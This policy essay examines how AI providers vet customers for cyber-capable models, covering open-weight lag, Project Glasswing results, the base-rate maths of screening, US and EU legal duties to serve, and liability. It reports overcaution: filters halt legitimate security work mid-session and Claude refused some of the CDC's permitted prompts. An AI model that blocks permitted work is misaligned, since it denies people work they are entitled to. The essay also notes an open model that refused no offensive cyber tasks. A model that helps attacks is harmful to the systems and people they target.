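Vetting only matters while attackers have no equally good alternative, and open-weight models are the obvious candidate. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a corporate network, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model at the time, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the long attack, it matched a model nearly seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

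In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, names GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next release, as the strongest open model. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap widened over the summer.

Downloaded models come with few protections. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given. Downloaded models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the comparable Claude models.

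If open models stay six or seven months behind the leading ones, anyone could download something similar to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, by about November. AISI warned against assuming the lag will stay the same, because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen since it began testing, and open developers might take longer to match them.

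Uren (2026) argued in a June cybersecurity newsletter on Lawfare that open models had already made the debate about Mythos moot. Uren read a new warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody could keep these capabilities in safe hands. That goes too far, because half a year is a long time in software maintenance. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, though Uren would be right if they didn't use it.

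The two routes to misuse are also connected. Anthropic says that Zhipu ran a campaign to copy the cyber skills of leading American models before releasing GLM-5.3. If that is true and the copying worked, weak checks on one company's ordinary accounts helped to produce an unrestricted model that anyone can run. How much time vetting gives defenders therefore depends partly on how well providers police ordinary accounts.

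### What defenders did with the time

*Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the defenders who are Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. Raters have so far judged more than 33,000 of the total critical or high in severity. Anthropic thinks the true number found is at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of its partners.

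Some partners also fixed the flaws they found. By May, Mozilla had found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model, according to Techzine. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical in severity.

The picture is much worse for open-source software that volunteers maintain. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, follows Anthropic's public ledger of its own finds. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 finds on 2 November, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, the ledger had gained almost 12,000 finds and 15 fixes.

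This may be less damning than Garrity says because the ledger leaves a lot out. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the same figures, points out that the ledger covers only what Anthropic reports to open-source projects. Repairs that Microsoft or Cisco quietly makes to its own products would not appear there. Mozilla's 271 repairs alone outnumber the ledger's 217. Garrity traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger lists as fixed, so the official count of fixes may be out of date.

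Delay is also partly deliberate, because Anthropic holds back the details of a flaw to give users time to update before attackers learn about it. It calls published flaws a "lagging indicator" for that reason. The caution makes sense because, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped.

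Even so, human labour is clearly holding up the repairs. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. Anthropic now offers free scans to projects that ask for them, which Garrity says moves the checking onto the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor flaws, with nine still waiting. This is a small sample from one project, but volunteers have to read the incorrect reports as well as the valid ones.

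Announcing a new programme for critical infrastructure and open-source software, Anthropic (2026) concedes that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The scanning results show that strong models help defenders find flaws, but not that withholding the models from other people made the public safer. That depends on whether repairs reached users before attackers got equivalent tools. Garrity reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws and therefore doubts that the danger was ever so great, but the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws in time.

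Nathan Lambert, who has long argued for open models, asks in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) whether a wave of critical flaws that people called "Black October" was when AI's cyber risks became real. He thinks overworked emergency teams may be a sign that the system is working, since more people are repairing the internet than before.

Another result favours wider access. According to Anthropic figures reported by CyberScoop, business customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks in the spring. The product was built on a model then on general sale. A firm repairing its own code doesn't need an outside volunteer to accept the fix. Our twelve-person code-review firm and its clients are in that position, which suggests that turning such firms away shuts out some of the people most able to act on a finding.

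### Honest work that gets blocked

Honest users usually run into the filters on Anthropic's general models first. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, a product manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might go to an older model instead.

Sebastian van de Meer, who has run a German-language technology blog since 2003, looks for security holes in his spare time and reports them to the owners. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026), he describes how a filter stopped Claude Opus 5.5 mid-session in September and a weaker model took over, though he says he wasn't doing anything offensive. He had already hit the same block several times while tracing why a program crashed. The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can set one off without typing anything suspicious.

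He applied to the Cyber Verification Program, showed a government photo ID, explained his work and pointed to his blog and public profiles as evidence. He got access. He thinks the restriction is right and would have worried more without it. But he had more than twenty years of public writing, while a student who has found her first serious bug has the same need and almost nothing to show a reviewer.

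In an earlier version of its help page, from July, Anthropic told applicants that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly".

Rules can also shut out legitimate users without anyone misjudging them. An independent penetration tester can't get the access her work needs, because Anthropic offers it only to organisations. Registering a company won't quickly help her, since a small firm without a recognised credential needs a year in business and two certified testers. These rules hinder attackers with newly registered companies and probably stop some, but they also exclude honest testers who work alone and honest first-year firms without a recognised credential.

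Some exclusions have nothing to do with risk. In early December, customers who bought Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service could join the programme only if they had an exemption from data retention. Anthropic says this is because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of flagged requests that the programme requires by default. If an organisation's red team goes over its user limit, the whole team loses access until the organisation removes someone. Applicants also can't correct a form after submitting it.

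Waiting for approval hurts some applicants more than others. A company with a year-round testing team can manage a month's delay, but a three-person firm that has promised a client a test by Friday may lose the job to a competitor that was approved earlier.

Organisations with the right contacts did better while there was no application form. Axios reported in June that they had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Most of the organisations Anthropic admitted had a good claim, but lobbying takes staff and introductions, and a regional hospital has fewer of both than a bank. Foreign organisations were also at a disadvantage with the next models. According to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), only some vetted American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 before October.

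### The privacy price

Successful applicants also give up some privacy. Besides proving their identity, they must normally let Anthropic keep their conversations and let people review the flagged ones. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes security specialists accepting closer surveillance of their activities in exchange for access to Claude without its filters.

For a security professional, conversations with the model are more sensitive than the passport. A penetration tester's requests may describe exactly how to break into a client's systems, and a thief who stole a month of them would know which systems to attack and how. Some of our firm's clients will refuse to let a company that sells a rival product store their source code, and the firm will have to choose between those clients and the model.

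Anthropic's misuse report shows how much a provider can see. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. It could then describe what those customers had sent, including surveillance footage of one person in Chengdu and working passwords for a Russian government database. The customers did not know that an American company was receiving any of it. Anthropic caught the misuse by reading these requests, and no provider can catch much misuse without reading some private material.

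Better engineering may reduce this burden. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that monitors for misuse automatically while the company keeps no data. It was not yet generally available in early December, and Anthropic has designed it for organisations. Individuals such as van de Meer, who have the least bargaining power, will probably be the last to benefit.

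### A million applicants

No provider has published how often its checks admit malicious applicants or refuse legitimate ones, so the following numbers are illustrative. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for an account and 1,000 of them are malicious. The provider screens everyone, and its checks catch 90 per cent of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the rest.

The checks stop 900 attackers and admit 100. They also refuse 5 per cent of 999,000 honest people, which is 49,950. The provider therefore refuses 50,850 people in total, about 98 per cent of them by mistake.

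This happens even though the screening is quite good, cutting the share of attackers among customers from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. There were 999 honest applicants for each attacker, so refusing even a small share of them produces far more refusals than refusing most of the attackers. For mistakes to fall to half of all refusals, the provider would have to wrongly refuse fewer than one honest applicant in a thousand, a rate about 55 times lower than the 5 per cent assumed here.

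Now suppose the provider gives everyone an ordinary account and screens only people who apply for a restricted capability, such as help building working attacks. Say 500 of 10,000 applicants are malicious, because attackers want the capability more than most people do. The checks are as accurate as before.

| | Screen everyone | Screen only the restricted tier |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants screened | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
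| Malicious applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Attackers refused | 900 | 450 |
| Attackers admitted | 100 | 50 |
| Honest people refused | 49,950 | 475 |
| Share of refusals that are mistakes | 98% | 51% |

Vetting only applicants to the restricted tier, instead of everyone, cuts the number of honest people refused by more than 99 per cent. Those still refused lose less, because they keep their ordinary accounts. The provider can also afford to have a second reviewer check every refusal. If each check took an hour, screening a million applicants would create enough refusals to occupy about 28 people full time for a year, while the restricted tier's ten thousand applicants would occupy one person for about six months.

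The improvement in the last row depends on attackers being common among the applicants. If only 50 of the 10,000 were malicious, the checks would stop 45 of them but refuse about 500 honest people, so more than nine in ten refusals would again be mistakes. The drop in the number of honest people refused doesn't depend on the guess about how many applicants are malicious, because it comes from screening fewer people.

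If the provider screens only the restricted tier, the other 500 malicious people get ordinary accounts without being checked in advance, and the provider has to rely on filters, monitoring and bans to deal with them. The 832 banned accounts and the fake dating apps suggest that these people would do some damage. Assuming that both kinds of screening are equally accurate is also a simplification. A reviewer with a file of evidence should catch more impostors than an automated sign-up check, but an attacker who bothers to apply for the restricted tier is probably better prepared.

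### When one attacker outweighs many refusals

Broad screening may be worthwhile even if most refusals are mistakes, because an attacker may do far more harm than a mistaken refusal. In the first version of the example, the provider refuses about 55 honest people for every attacker it stops, so 98 per cent of refusals are mistakes. If losing an AI account only irritates an honest person for a few hours, preventing one break-in easily makes up for 55 mistaken refusals. The ShinyHunters affiliates reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records at a single airline.

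But refusing an attacker doesn't prevent all the harm he would have done, since he can use something else. Suppose he could do 80 per cent as much damage with a downloaded model. Refusing him then prevents only a fifth of the harm, and the break-even point rises from 55 honest people refused per attacker to nearly 280. For ordinary tasks such as writing scam emails, an open-weight model is almost as useful as a frontier one, so refusing him achieves little. Refusing him achieves more in the restricted tier, because open models are half a year behind there, and the provider refuses only about one honest person per attacker. The reply therefore supports strict checks on the restricted tier much more strongly than checks on everybody.

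A wrongful refusal can also harm people other than the applicant. If a provider wrongly turns away a hospital's security team, a hole the team would have closed may stay open until an attacker with GLM-5.3 finds it, and the patients are most at risk. This risk is much greater when the applicant wants to join a defensive security programme than when they want help with a cover letter, so wrongful refusals do the most damage in the same tier where an admitted attacker can.

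The reply is strongest where a single success could be catastrophic. If a capability would help someone make a biological weapon, a provider could reasonably refuse thousands of honest researchers to stop one person, at least while the same help isn't available from an open model. That justifies a small tier with very demanding checks for that capability, but not identity checks for ordinary tasks such as tidying a spreadsheet.

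Some attackers will pass any check, like the 50 admitted to the restricted tier in the example. What the provider can do about them depends on what it sees after admission. Monitoring can also help customers whose keys are stolen, because a stolen key looks legitimate until someone reads the requests. Monitoring is therefore the hardest burden to remove for vetted users. If a provider let them all keep their conversations entirely private, it would have to rely on an admission check that, in the example, misses one attacker in ten.

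## Could a duty to serve AI customers survive in court?

If an American regulator ordered AI providers to accept every qualified customer, at least one would probably sue. Its easiest argument would be that the regulator had no power to give the order.

### Who could impose the duty?

The FCC already regulates telephone companies as common carriers, so it is the natural agency to try to impose a duty to serve on AI providers. Its long fight over net neutrality suggests that it would lose in court. Net neutrality is the principle that internet companies should carry all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing any of it. The FCC imposed it in 2015 by declaring broadband companies common carriers, reversed itself during the first Trump administration, and tried again in 2024. An appeals court had upheld both the 2015 rules and their repeal because judges then had to accept any reasonable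 agency reading of an unclear statute, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Loper Bright Delivers Another Death Blow to Net Neutrality*. The Supreme Court ended that deference in June 2024, in *Loper Bright*, so judges now have to find the best reading themselves.

On 2 January 2025 three judges of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously struck down the FCC's 2024 net neutrality rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025) recounts that another panel had already called net neutrality a likely "major question", meaning one so important that an agency can't decide it without clear permission from Congress. The January ruling rested on the simpler ground that broadband companies offer only an "information service", whereas common carrier duties in the Communications Act apply to a "telecommunications service". Inside Global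 Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) points out that this leaves the FCC with no general role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts.

AI models fit the FCC's powers even less well than broadband does. The Act defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing without changing its form or content. Broadband companies move data unchanged and still fell outside that category, whereas a model is designed to return something different from what the user sent. The Act's definition of an information service includes a capability for generating or transforming information, which describes a chatbot rather well.

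The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition, would also have trouble defending such a duty in court. In 2024 a federal court in Texas struck down its rule against non-compete clauses, holding that Congress hadn't given it the power to write such rules, and the FTC later dropped its appeal. Ordinary antitrust law offers little more support, since the Supreme Court treated a monopolist's duty to deal with its rivals as a rare exception in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Windsurf would first have had to show that Anthropic was a monopolist, which would have been hard because Windsurf had other suppliers.

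The duty would almost certainly need an act of Congress. Congress has clear power to regulate interstate businesses, and since *Munn* the courts have often let legislatures set the terms on which such businesses serve the public. Drafting the statute would be harder, because providers change their vetted tiers faster than Congress can amend a law. If Congress leaves gaps for an agency to fill, providers will argue in court about the best reading of each one. Under *Loper Bright*, however, Congress may still expressly give an agency discretion. A statute could define the covered companies by a measurable test and state that the agency decides which capabilities need vetting.

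A state could impose a duty to serve without waiting for Washington. California passed its own net neutrality law after the FCC's repeal, and New York makes broadband companies offer poorer households a plan for about $15 a month. Federal appeals courts refused to stop either law. A similar law for AI would face an objection that the AI developer xAI has raised against Colorado, that a state can't regulate what a company does entirely outside its borders. It might also be short-lived, since senators were drafting a bill in September that would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

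### Is a model's answer the provider's speech?

Even a well-drafted statute would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which restricts the government, not companies. A customer whom Anthropic turns away therefore has no free-speech claim against the company, but Anthropic might have one against the government if it were ordered to take the customer back. EFF, the digital-rights group, argues that limits on access to models also burden users' expression, relying on encryption cases from the 1990s in which courts recognised that code can be speech. But EFF makes that argument against government restrictions such as the June export order, and it wouldn't help a user whose provider chose to close her account.

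The older access cases mostly favour the customer. In *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980), a security guard stopped high-school students from collecting signatures in a California shopping centre. California's highest court held that the state constitution allowed them to petition there, and the owner objected that the state was making him host other people's views. The US Supreme Court sided with the students. It reasoned that the centre was open to the public, nobody was likely to mistake the petition for the owner's opinion, the state hadn't chosen the message, and the owner could post a sign disowning it. He also failed to show that the students reduced the value of his property enough for the state to owe him compensation.

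*Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* concerned a rule requiring cable companies to carry local television stations. The Supreme Court accepted that a cable company speaks when it chooses its channels. But because the rule didn't depend on what the stations said, the government only had to show that the rule served an important purpose and didn't burden much more speech than necessary. In 1994 the Court sent the case back for better evidence that local stations were in danger, and in 1997 it upheld the rule by five votes to four. The Court gave great weight to the cable company's control over what came down the wire into a subscriber's home.

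*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) helps providers more. Florida and Texas had limited large social media companies' ability to remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a company makes protected editorial choices when it selects and ranks other people's posts by its own standards, as Facebook does in its news feed. A state may not interfere with those choices just to get what it considers a better balance of views. The majority left open whether the same is true of a feed that only follows the user's behaviour. Justice Barrett, concurring, wondered whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it leaves the decision to an AI.

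If choosing which of other people's posts to show is speech, writing an answer seems even more clearly to be speech. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes this argument for the industry. A 2024 Colorado law required developers of AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined to exclude efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. xAI says that to comply it would have to alter its model, Grok, so that its answers on contested subjects matched the state's opinions. It stresses that developers choose a model's training data much as an editor chooses what to print. Developers also decide how a model should discuss politics and what it should refuse, and these choices reflect somebody's values.

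The argument is weaker for most of what models produce. Nobody at xAI sees an answer before the user does. Providers warn that answers may be wrong, and OpenAI's terms generally make the user the owner of the output, unlike a newspaper with its editorials. In its complaint, xAI describes customers using Grok to screen résumés and run fraud checks on mortgages, and it's hard to see a fraud check as xAI's contribution to public debate. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output of a Character.AI chatbot was speech. A mother had sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had spent months talking to the chatbot.

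xAI's suit hasn't settled the matter. The Justice Department moved to join it on 24 April 2026, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Three days later a magistrate judge granted both sides' request to pause the case and the law's enforcement, in Chung's *Minute Order* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) adds that the pause would last until two weeks after the court ruled on an injunction. Colorado then repealed the law, as Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted in July. By October the state was writing rules under a replacement due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the litigation was still going, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid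 Lawsuit*.

xAI has also challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures, again on free-speech grounds. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that in September the court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed. Judges can often decide these cases without ruling on whether a model's answers are speech, so an answer could take years.

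### Accepting a customer and writing an answer

A duty to serve might not have to wait for a ruling on whether a model's output is protected speech, because a law can require a provider to open an account without telling it what the model must say. But a customer with an account can still be refused answers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public-health agency, was using a general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic later worked with the agency to fix this, but a duty to accept customers wouldn't have required it to.

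The Supreme Court has drawn a similar line between having to deal with someone and having to express a message. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), it let Congress require law schools to admit military recruiters on the same terms as other employers if their universities wanted federal money, because hosting a recruiter doesn't imply that the school agrees with him. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), which xAI cites, it held that Colorado couldn't make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. She had said she would work with gay customers on other projects, and the Court protected her from having to write a message, not from having to accept a client. A law requiring Anthropic to open an account for our twelve-person code-review firm looks like the recruiter case, while a law dictating what Claude must say about abortion looks like the wedding-site case and would almost certainly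 fail.

Providers can fairly reply that the students in the shopping centre brought their own petition, but a model would write the petition for them. If Anthropic had to accept a white supremacist group as a customer, Claude might end up drafting its leaflets. I think the answer is to let providers control what their models write, as long as they apply the same limits to everyone. Claude could then refuse to draft such leaflets for anyone, and the group could still use it for its accounts.

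This leaves a loophole, since a provider could accept an unwanted customer and then have the model refuse nearly everything that customer asked. The law would also have to forbid treating customers differently based on who they are, except for published reasons such as failed identity checks. That is still a rule about how a business treats its customers, and courts have long accepted such rules for hotels and restaurants.

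The duty is harder to defend for the vetted tiers. If the law required a provider to write working attacks for everyone who passed a check, it would be ordering particular content, and EFF's principle that code is speech would then support the provider. A court might see an exploit as a tool rather than an opinion, but Congress could avoid the risk by requiring fair access only to the restricted capabilities that providers choose to sell.

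Congress would also need evidence. If a court decided that the duty burdened speech at all, it would probably use the *Turner* test. A statute that relied only on market power would be vulnerable, because cable companies had a much firmer hold over households than any AI provider has over its customers. A statute would have a better chance if Congress also justified it with proof that people lose accounts for no stated reason, or that every provider avoids the same customers.

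### Does a provider have to serve the army?

The US military has pushed harder than any other customer for access to Claude on its own terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

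On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the two limits. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and stop its partners from working with it, or might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to compel it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The Pentagon formally applied the label within days.

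Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the law sends some supply-chain decisions straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which generally can't hear the company's other claims (Dorf on Law, *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?*, 2026). The two courts disagreed about how the government had behaved.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had given it no chance to respond first. The statute before her concerned an "adversary" who might sabotage a military system, and the record showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. She added that a company can hardly be both a threat to national security and so essential to it that the state must compel its services. Her ruling struck down that label, the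 government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

The appeals court in Washington upheld a second label on 25 September, by two votes to one. That label rested on a 2018 law whose broader definition covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions. The majority took seriously the danger that an over-restricted model could fail during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also found that the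 Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions on AI regulation.

Judge Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" implied deception, while Anthropic had been open about its limits. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018.

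Hegseth never carried out his threat to compel service, so neither court decided whether he could have. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept and prioritise orders that national defence requires. The Commerce Department's rules under the Act have let a supplier reject such an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, provided the supplier doesn't discriminate among customers. That exception resembles the usual limit on a duty to serve. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were established terms, and the Pentagon could have answered that terms of sale cover matters like payment and delivery, not limits on how soldiers use the product.

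The dispute shows the risk of wording a duty to serve too broadly. Some arguments for common carriage, including the blog essay *LLMs should be common carriers*, propose a standard of "any lawful use." Under a statute with that standard, the Pentagon could have asked a court to order Anthropic to supply Claude for surveillance that was legal only because Congress hadn't considered it, without needing to threaten the company.

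There is a serious case for that result. Writing for the Trump-allied America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but he objects to a vendor staying in a critical system while keeping control over lawful military uses. Elected governments, unlike Anthropic's executives, answer to voters for how they fight.

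But the Pentagon could protect that principle by buying from someone else. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that it had other suppliers, and Judge Lin noted that it was free to use them. A common carrier's duty also covered only the service it offered, and Anthropic had never offered autonomous weapons. A duty to serve could keep this limit by letting providers prohibit uses in their published terms but not exclude particular customers. The Pentagon would have had little to complain about under such a rule, because Anthropic already let it do more than ordinary customers could, including offensive cyber operations.

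### Who pays when a customer does harm?

A carrier that had to serve everyone usually wasn't liable for what its customers sent. New York's highest court applied this rule to telephones in 1974, holding that a telephone company hadn't published the recorded insults about a bishop that a subscriber played to anyone who called. But carriers had to pay for goods they lost or damaged, often without proof of carelessness, because they had custody of the goods.

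AI providers can't count on the same protection. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. But a model writes its own answers, and the law probably doesn't protect a company that helps create the content. Firmly claiming an answer as their own speech also makes it harder for providers to deny responsibility for it.

Congress may go further. The Senate draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, Stan reports. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The draft came from talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, and no text had appeared by mid-September.

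Suppose an ordinary account earns a provider $100 a year, and the provider estimates a one-in-a-million chance that the customer will do $200 million of damage. The expected damage is $200, twice what the account earns. A provider that might have to pay for the damage would want to refuse the customer, but a duty to serve would prevent that. It would then charge everybody more or make the model refuse more requests, and honest customers would be worse off either way. Making the provider pay is also unfair, because the law required it to serve the customer.

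The two duties don't always conflict. A duty of care usually requires reasonable precautions, not perfect results, and a court would be unlikely to find a provider unreasonable for accepting a customer that a statute required it to accept. The Senate draft, as reported, concerns how companies design models and covers only catastrophic risks, so most wrongdoing by customers would fall outside it. But providers wouldn't know how a court would rule until after a disaster. The same kind of uncertainty leads banks to drop customers who are probably harmless.

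A safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it has taken specified steps, could remove most of the problem. American law already protects banks from being sued by customers whom they report as suspicious. An AI version could say that a provider isn't liable for admitting someone who passed the required checks, unless it later ignored signs of misuse. The old rule on inspecting suspicious parcels worked much like this. The provider would also need protection when it wrongly refused someone in good faith under the published rules. It should have to correct the mistake but not pay damages.

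The safe harbour should cover only the provider's choice of customer. A provider controls how its model is trained and how good its filters are, so it can fairly be held liable for those, just as a carrier was liable for goods in its possession. If the safe harbour also covered the model's design, a company could meet a checklist and then stop improving its filters, and a checklist for AI would be out of date within months.

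A safe harbour would also leave some victims with nobody to sue except a hacker they can't find. The United States faced a similar problem with childhood vaccines in the 1980s, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. Congress protected the manufacturers from most claims and set up a fund for injured people, financed by a tax on each dose. A small levy on large AI providers could pay for a similar fund, though it's harder to show that a model's help made a cyber attack possible than that a vaccine caused an injury.

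### What European law already requires

Constantin remarks that the Pentagon fight couldn't take this form in Europe. A European company that lost access to a model would probably turn first to competition law, which goes further than American antitrust in making dominant firms deal with others. But the traditional test was strict. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the rival could refuse unless the network was indispensable and the refusal would probably eliminate competition from the smaller paper.

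The court relaxed the test in February 2025. Google had refused to make an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The court held that when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, refusing access can be illegal even if the platform isn't indispensable. The company can still refuse for good reasons, such as protecting the platform's security, and may be able to charge a fair fee. AI companies also build their APIs for others to use, so Windsurf would have had a better argument in Europe than in America.

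It would still have had to show that Anthropic was dominant. European courts usually presume that a company with at least half the market is dominant, and Anthropic's estimated share of API spending was below that. A company can be dominant with a smaller share, but that is hard to prove in a market where the lead changes every few months.

The Digital Markets Act avoids this problem by listing the services it covers and designating large companies as "gatekeepers". The European Commission has declined to extend the Act to generative AI, but the list includes search engines and virtual assistants, so the Commission could still designate a chatbot under an existing category.

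The Commission's moves on AI in early 2026 mostly concerned AI companies' access to other firms' platforms, not customers' access to AI. In January it began to specify how Google must let rival AI services use the same Android features as Google's own assistant, Gemini. In February it told Meta that it planned to make the company let competing AI assistants back onto WhatsApp during its investigation of their exclusion. These steps may give customers more assistants to choose from, but they don't require any provider to accept a particular customer.

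Two broader European laws come closer to protecting a refused customer. A 2018 regulation bars companies that sell online services from refusing customers, or offering them different terms, because of their nationality or where in the EU they live. A provider that sells to people in France can't normally turn away someone for being Portuguese, although it doesn't have to sell in Europe at all. The regulation protects only customers who buy for their own use, so it probably wouldn't cover our firm, which builds the model into a product.

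The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also gives people rights when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. They can contest the decision, ask for a human to review it, and get a meaningful explanation of how the system reached it. A freelance security tester in Lisbon who failed OpenAI's automated identity check might be able to use these rights. She would have to persuade a regulator or court that losing access affected her about as much as a refused loan would. She would have a reasonable case if she needed the access to earn her living.

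## What would a rule with open default access and vetted tiers look like?

Nobody appears to have published a rule that gives every customer a right to ordinary access and reserves vetting for dangerous capabilities, though several proposals include one of these two parts. The rule described here combines them, drawing on existing carrier law, bank law and AI companies' own programmes. No legislature has considered the combination.

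*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) gives the fullest account of how vetted tiers could work. Under its proposal, anyone could use small, deliberately limited models, anonymously if they liked. Researchers and businesses could use more capable models, with identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Only vetted organisations with a legitimate need could use frontier models, and the provider would log their use. Public bodies such as national AI safety institutes would run the tiers.

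This would take frontier models away from people who already use them for tasks like tidying a spreadsheet. A system's tier would also be the highest it reaches on any of four measures, including autonomy. Systems that can start sub-agents get the top autonomy score. Ordinary coding tools already do this, so our twelve-person code-review firm might need vetting to review code. Both problems come from sorting whole models. Anthropic and OpenAI already sell the same model with different levels of safeguards, so a rule can restrict help with building attacks and leave the rest of the model open.

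The neutrality statute drafted by Ramzanali and Rajan comes closest to a duty to provide open access, but it has no vetted tiers. A Senate draft, the AI AGENT Act, combines equal access with identity checks, though its purpose is to let people choose AI agents to act for them online. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that platforms with at least 50 million American customers would have to keep an interface open to those agents. Senator Warner's office's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would let an agent in on the same terms as its user and give a federal commission 180 days to write rules for authenticating agents. The bill gives nobody a right to use a model, but its structure is worth copying. Congress would put the right of access in the statute and leave the identity checks, which go out of date faster, to an agency.

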